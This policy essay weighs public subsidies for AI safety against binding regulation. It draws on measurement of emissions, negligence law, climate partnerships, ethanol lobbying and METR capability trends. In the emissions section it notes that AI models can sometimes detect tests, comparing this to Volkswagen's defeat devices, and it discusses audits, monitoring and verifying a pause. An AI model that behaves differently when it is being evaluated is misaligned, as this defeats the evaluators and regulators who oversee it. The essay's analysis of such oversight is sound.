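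### What measurement makes possible

For decades, oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, without knowing exactly where. Infrared cameras and satellites can now trace a leak to a particular site, and some operators have repaired large leaks within days of hearing about them. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law that will extend its methane monitoring requirements to imported oil, gas and coal. Officials could hardly have enforced this abroad when someone had to walk around a site with an instrument to find a leak.

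But detecting a leak doesn't mean that anyone will fix it. Measurement makes a rule enforceable, though somebody with authority still has to enforce it. UNEP, which uses satellites to alert governments and companies to large leaks, reported in 2024 that about 1 per cent of its alerts had received a response. A year later the figure was still only 12 per cent.

Fuel economy standards for American cars depend on a similar advance, a test in which officials run each car through a fixed routine on rollers so that they can compare models. Volkswagen later programmed diesel cars to detect such a test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars on ordinary roads. AI developers face a version of this problem even when nobody intends to cheat, because models can sometimes detect tests. Regulators would therefore need to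 observe AI systems in normal use as well.

In AI, good measurement is still expensive. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, often needs months of staff time for a single set of tests, because its staff have to time people on the same tasks, run the model many times and read the records to find out why it failed. Public money could pay for software that does more of this work, and for standard tests that any developer or regulator can use. The EU passed its AI Act before the measurement methods it relies on were ready. The Act calls for evaluations with standardised, up-to-date methods, but developers still largely decide how to test their own systems.

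Secrecy is another obstacle, because companies don't want outsiders to copy their models. Some chips contain a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A company could load its encrypted model into the enclave, and an auditor could load encrypted questions that the company has never seen. The chip would run the test and release only the agreed results, so the auditor could not copy the model and the company could not train it on the questions.

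A company could also use a cryptographic proof, which shows that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data. But for a large model, producing the proof still takes many times more computation than the calculation itself. Enclaves need much less computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into them. It is reasonable to subsidise research that makes both methods more efficient and secure, because this would remove one of the companies' better reasons for refusing inspection.

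### How a cheap safeguard can become a legal duty

A safeguard can become compulsory without a new law, because courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Arbel argues that subsidies could establish good safety practices as the standard of reasonable care, and that regulators could use this standard when they act.

The cost of a precaution matters in such a case. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if:

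*B < P · L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing £500 million. The expected loss is £5 million, so leaving out the safeguard is not negligent under this test. If public research brings the cost down to £2 million, leaving it out becomes negligent without any new legislation. Judges consider how expensive a precaution would have been, though they do not apply the formula mechanically.

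An earlier case of Hand's fits Arbel's argument even better. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but in 1932 Hand held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap device.

This works less well for catastrophes. Courts act after the harm, and victims have to prove what caused it. If a disaster costs £1 trillion and the company responsible is worth £200 billion, the company can pay at most a fifth of the damage, so even the certainty of being sued would deter it too little. A developer could also argue that it took reasonable care because it met the subsidised standard, even if it knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

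Arbel gives another example of practice coming before law. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own body to establish safety norms before regulators wrote them into rules. The White House accord calls for something similar from AI companies, but the United States has no AI regulator with powers comparable to those of its nuclear regulator. Nuclear operators already answered to a federal agency that could close a plant, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty.

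### When a promised technology becomes a reason to wait

In July 2005 the United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Canada joined two years later. The members produced about half of the world's emissions. They formed eight groups of officials and companies to spread cleaner technology in industries such as steel, cement and coal mining, but the partnership set no limits on emissions. The United States and Australia were then refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and critics, including Senator John McCain, called the partnership a public relations exercise.

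The partnership's small budget supports its critics. Australia promised A$100 million over five years, too little to seriously change how half the world produced steel and electricity. But the partnership probably did little by itself to delay rules or treaties. It gave unwilling governments an alternative to cite, but did not stop their successors from changing course. Japan kept its Kyoto limit throughout, and Australia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2007, just after a change of government, while remaining in the partnership. The members wound it up in 2011.

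Experiments published in 2019 by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein give more direct evidence that an easy measure can reduce support for a hard one. They asked people about a carbon tax, and some participants could also choose a policy that gave households green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax fell when the easier policy was available, including among people involved in policymaking. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the easier policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Support for the easier policy did not fall.

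This suggests that a subsidy does more political damage when its supporters exaggerate what it can do. A minister who presents safety grants as the solution to dangerous AI, rather than as a way to find out which rules would work, gives voters a reason to oppose anything more expensive. The American government currently leans towards presenting them as the solution. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when it announced the accord (Robles, 2026). But the accord did not create that preference, since the administration had opposed regulation long before.

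### Subsidised companies and political power

A subsidised industry can also become strong enough to shape the rules for its own benefit. The United States began subsidising maize ethanol with a tax break in 1978. Congress let the main tax credit expire at the end of 2011, when it was costing about $6 billion a year. By then the industry benefited from a more valuable law, which requires fuel companies to blend biofuel into petrol. That law is still in force, although Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that American maize ethanol was probably no better for the climate than petrol.

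The ethanol producers used their influence to support a rule, as Meckling's theory predicts, but that rule may not help the climate. An AI company that received public money to develop a safety method might similarly press governments to require that method, even after somebody invents a better one. Smaller rivals would then have to pay for the required method or leave the market.

Leading AI companies and their investors have plenty of political influence without subsidies. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a campaign organisation that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. A safety credit worth a few million pounds would add little to either side. Who receives public money probably matters more than the amount.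 A university laboratory or a testing organisation has less to lose from a strict rule than a developer does, and officials may trust its advice more when they write one.

### Comparing the speed of safety and the speed of AI

Between 1980 and 2012, the cost per watt of making solar panels halved about every 6.7 years. AI has been changing much faster. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. This time doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others are closer to four months.

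If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, it will go from one hour to 64 hours in two years. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 11 hours. Danger doesn't rise in exact proportion to task length, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond about 16 hours. But a safety programme that took as long as solar power to develop would clearly arrive too late.

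Solar panels are a poor guide to some safety work, though, because software can be improved without building factories. Over roughly a year, the extra computation needed to run Anthropic's misuse classifiers halved about every two and a half months. This is only one safeguard, and the easiest reductions may have come first, but it shows that the extra computation needed for safety can sometimes fall as fast as capability rises.

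How soon a subsidy pays off therefore depends on what the money buys. These are rough estimates:

| What the money buys | Time before it helps | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper classifiers and monitors | Months to a year | Developing software that companies can add to existing models |
| Tests for known dangers | Months to two years | Designing the tests and checking that they measure the right thing |
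| Audits in secure enclaves | One to two years | Agreeing on procedures and fixing security weaknesses |
| New safety researchers | One to six years | Retraining engineers, or taking students through a doctorate |
| Monitoring built into chips | Three years or more | Designing new chips and replacing old ones |
| Ways to align systems more capable than people | Unknown | Finding a method and a way to check it |

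Administration adds to these times. Britain's Alignment Project awarded its first grants about seven months after it was announced, so a one-year project would finish about 19 months after the announcement. Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine scheme took three years to go from pledges to supply contracts, even though the vaccine was nearly finished.

Binding rules may be no faster than innovation policy. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. Voluntary promises can come much sooner, as the accord did, because they need no new law or enforcement agency. A government that expects to need binding rules within two years has to begin preparing them now, whatever it spends on research.

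In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare for rules without yet deciding what those rules should be. They want governments to hire experts, test models before release, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report on their systems, and write definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies very little. The plan would shorten the delay between an alarming discovery and a competent response. But some of it, such as compulsory reporting, requires new law, so it does not entirely avoid the political problem that makes subsidies attractive. A government could also build this capacity and never use it.

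### What a pause would add

A pause in capability research would help most with work that takes longer than the time available. Suppose AI systems will reach a dangerous level in two years and a research project that could make them safe needs three. More money may not shorten the project if each experiment has to wait for the previous one. A one-year pause would let the project finish in time, but only if somebody had already funded it. Otherwise, companies would end the pause with little more protection than they had before.

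Researchers could also study one generation of models thoroughly. At present, a developer may have replaced a model by the time a six-month test of it is finished.

The benefit would shrink if companies kept buying chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a company would have four times as much after a year. In Gan's model, that doubles the speed of capability research when it resumes. A pause might therefore need to end gradually, or to limit chip purchases as well.

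Supporters of a pause disagree about how long it would have to last. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think learning to build very advanced AI safely could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as the likely result of the present course. They do not expect governments to agree on a halt immediately, so they propose first building an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they decided to.

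Much of what a pause would require is safety technology that governments could fund before they agree to one. Each country would need to know that the others had really stopped, for example by tracking where advanced chips are and detecting whether anyone is using them to train a large model. Companies have little reason to develop such tools, since few customers want them and they could one day restrict the companies' own business. But new monitoring features would not help with the millions of chips that companies have already installed, so inspectors would need another way to check those.
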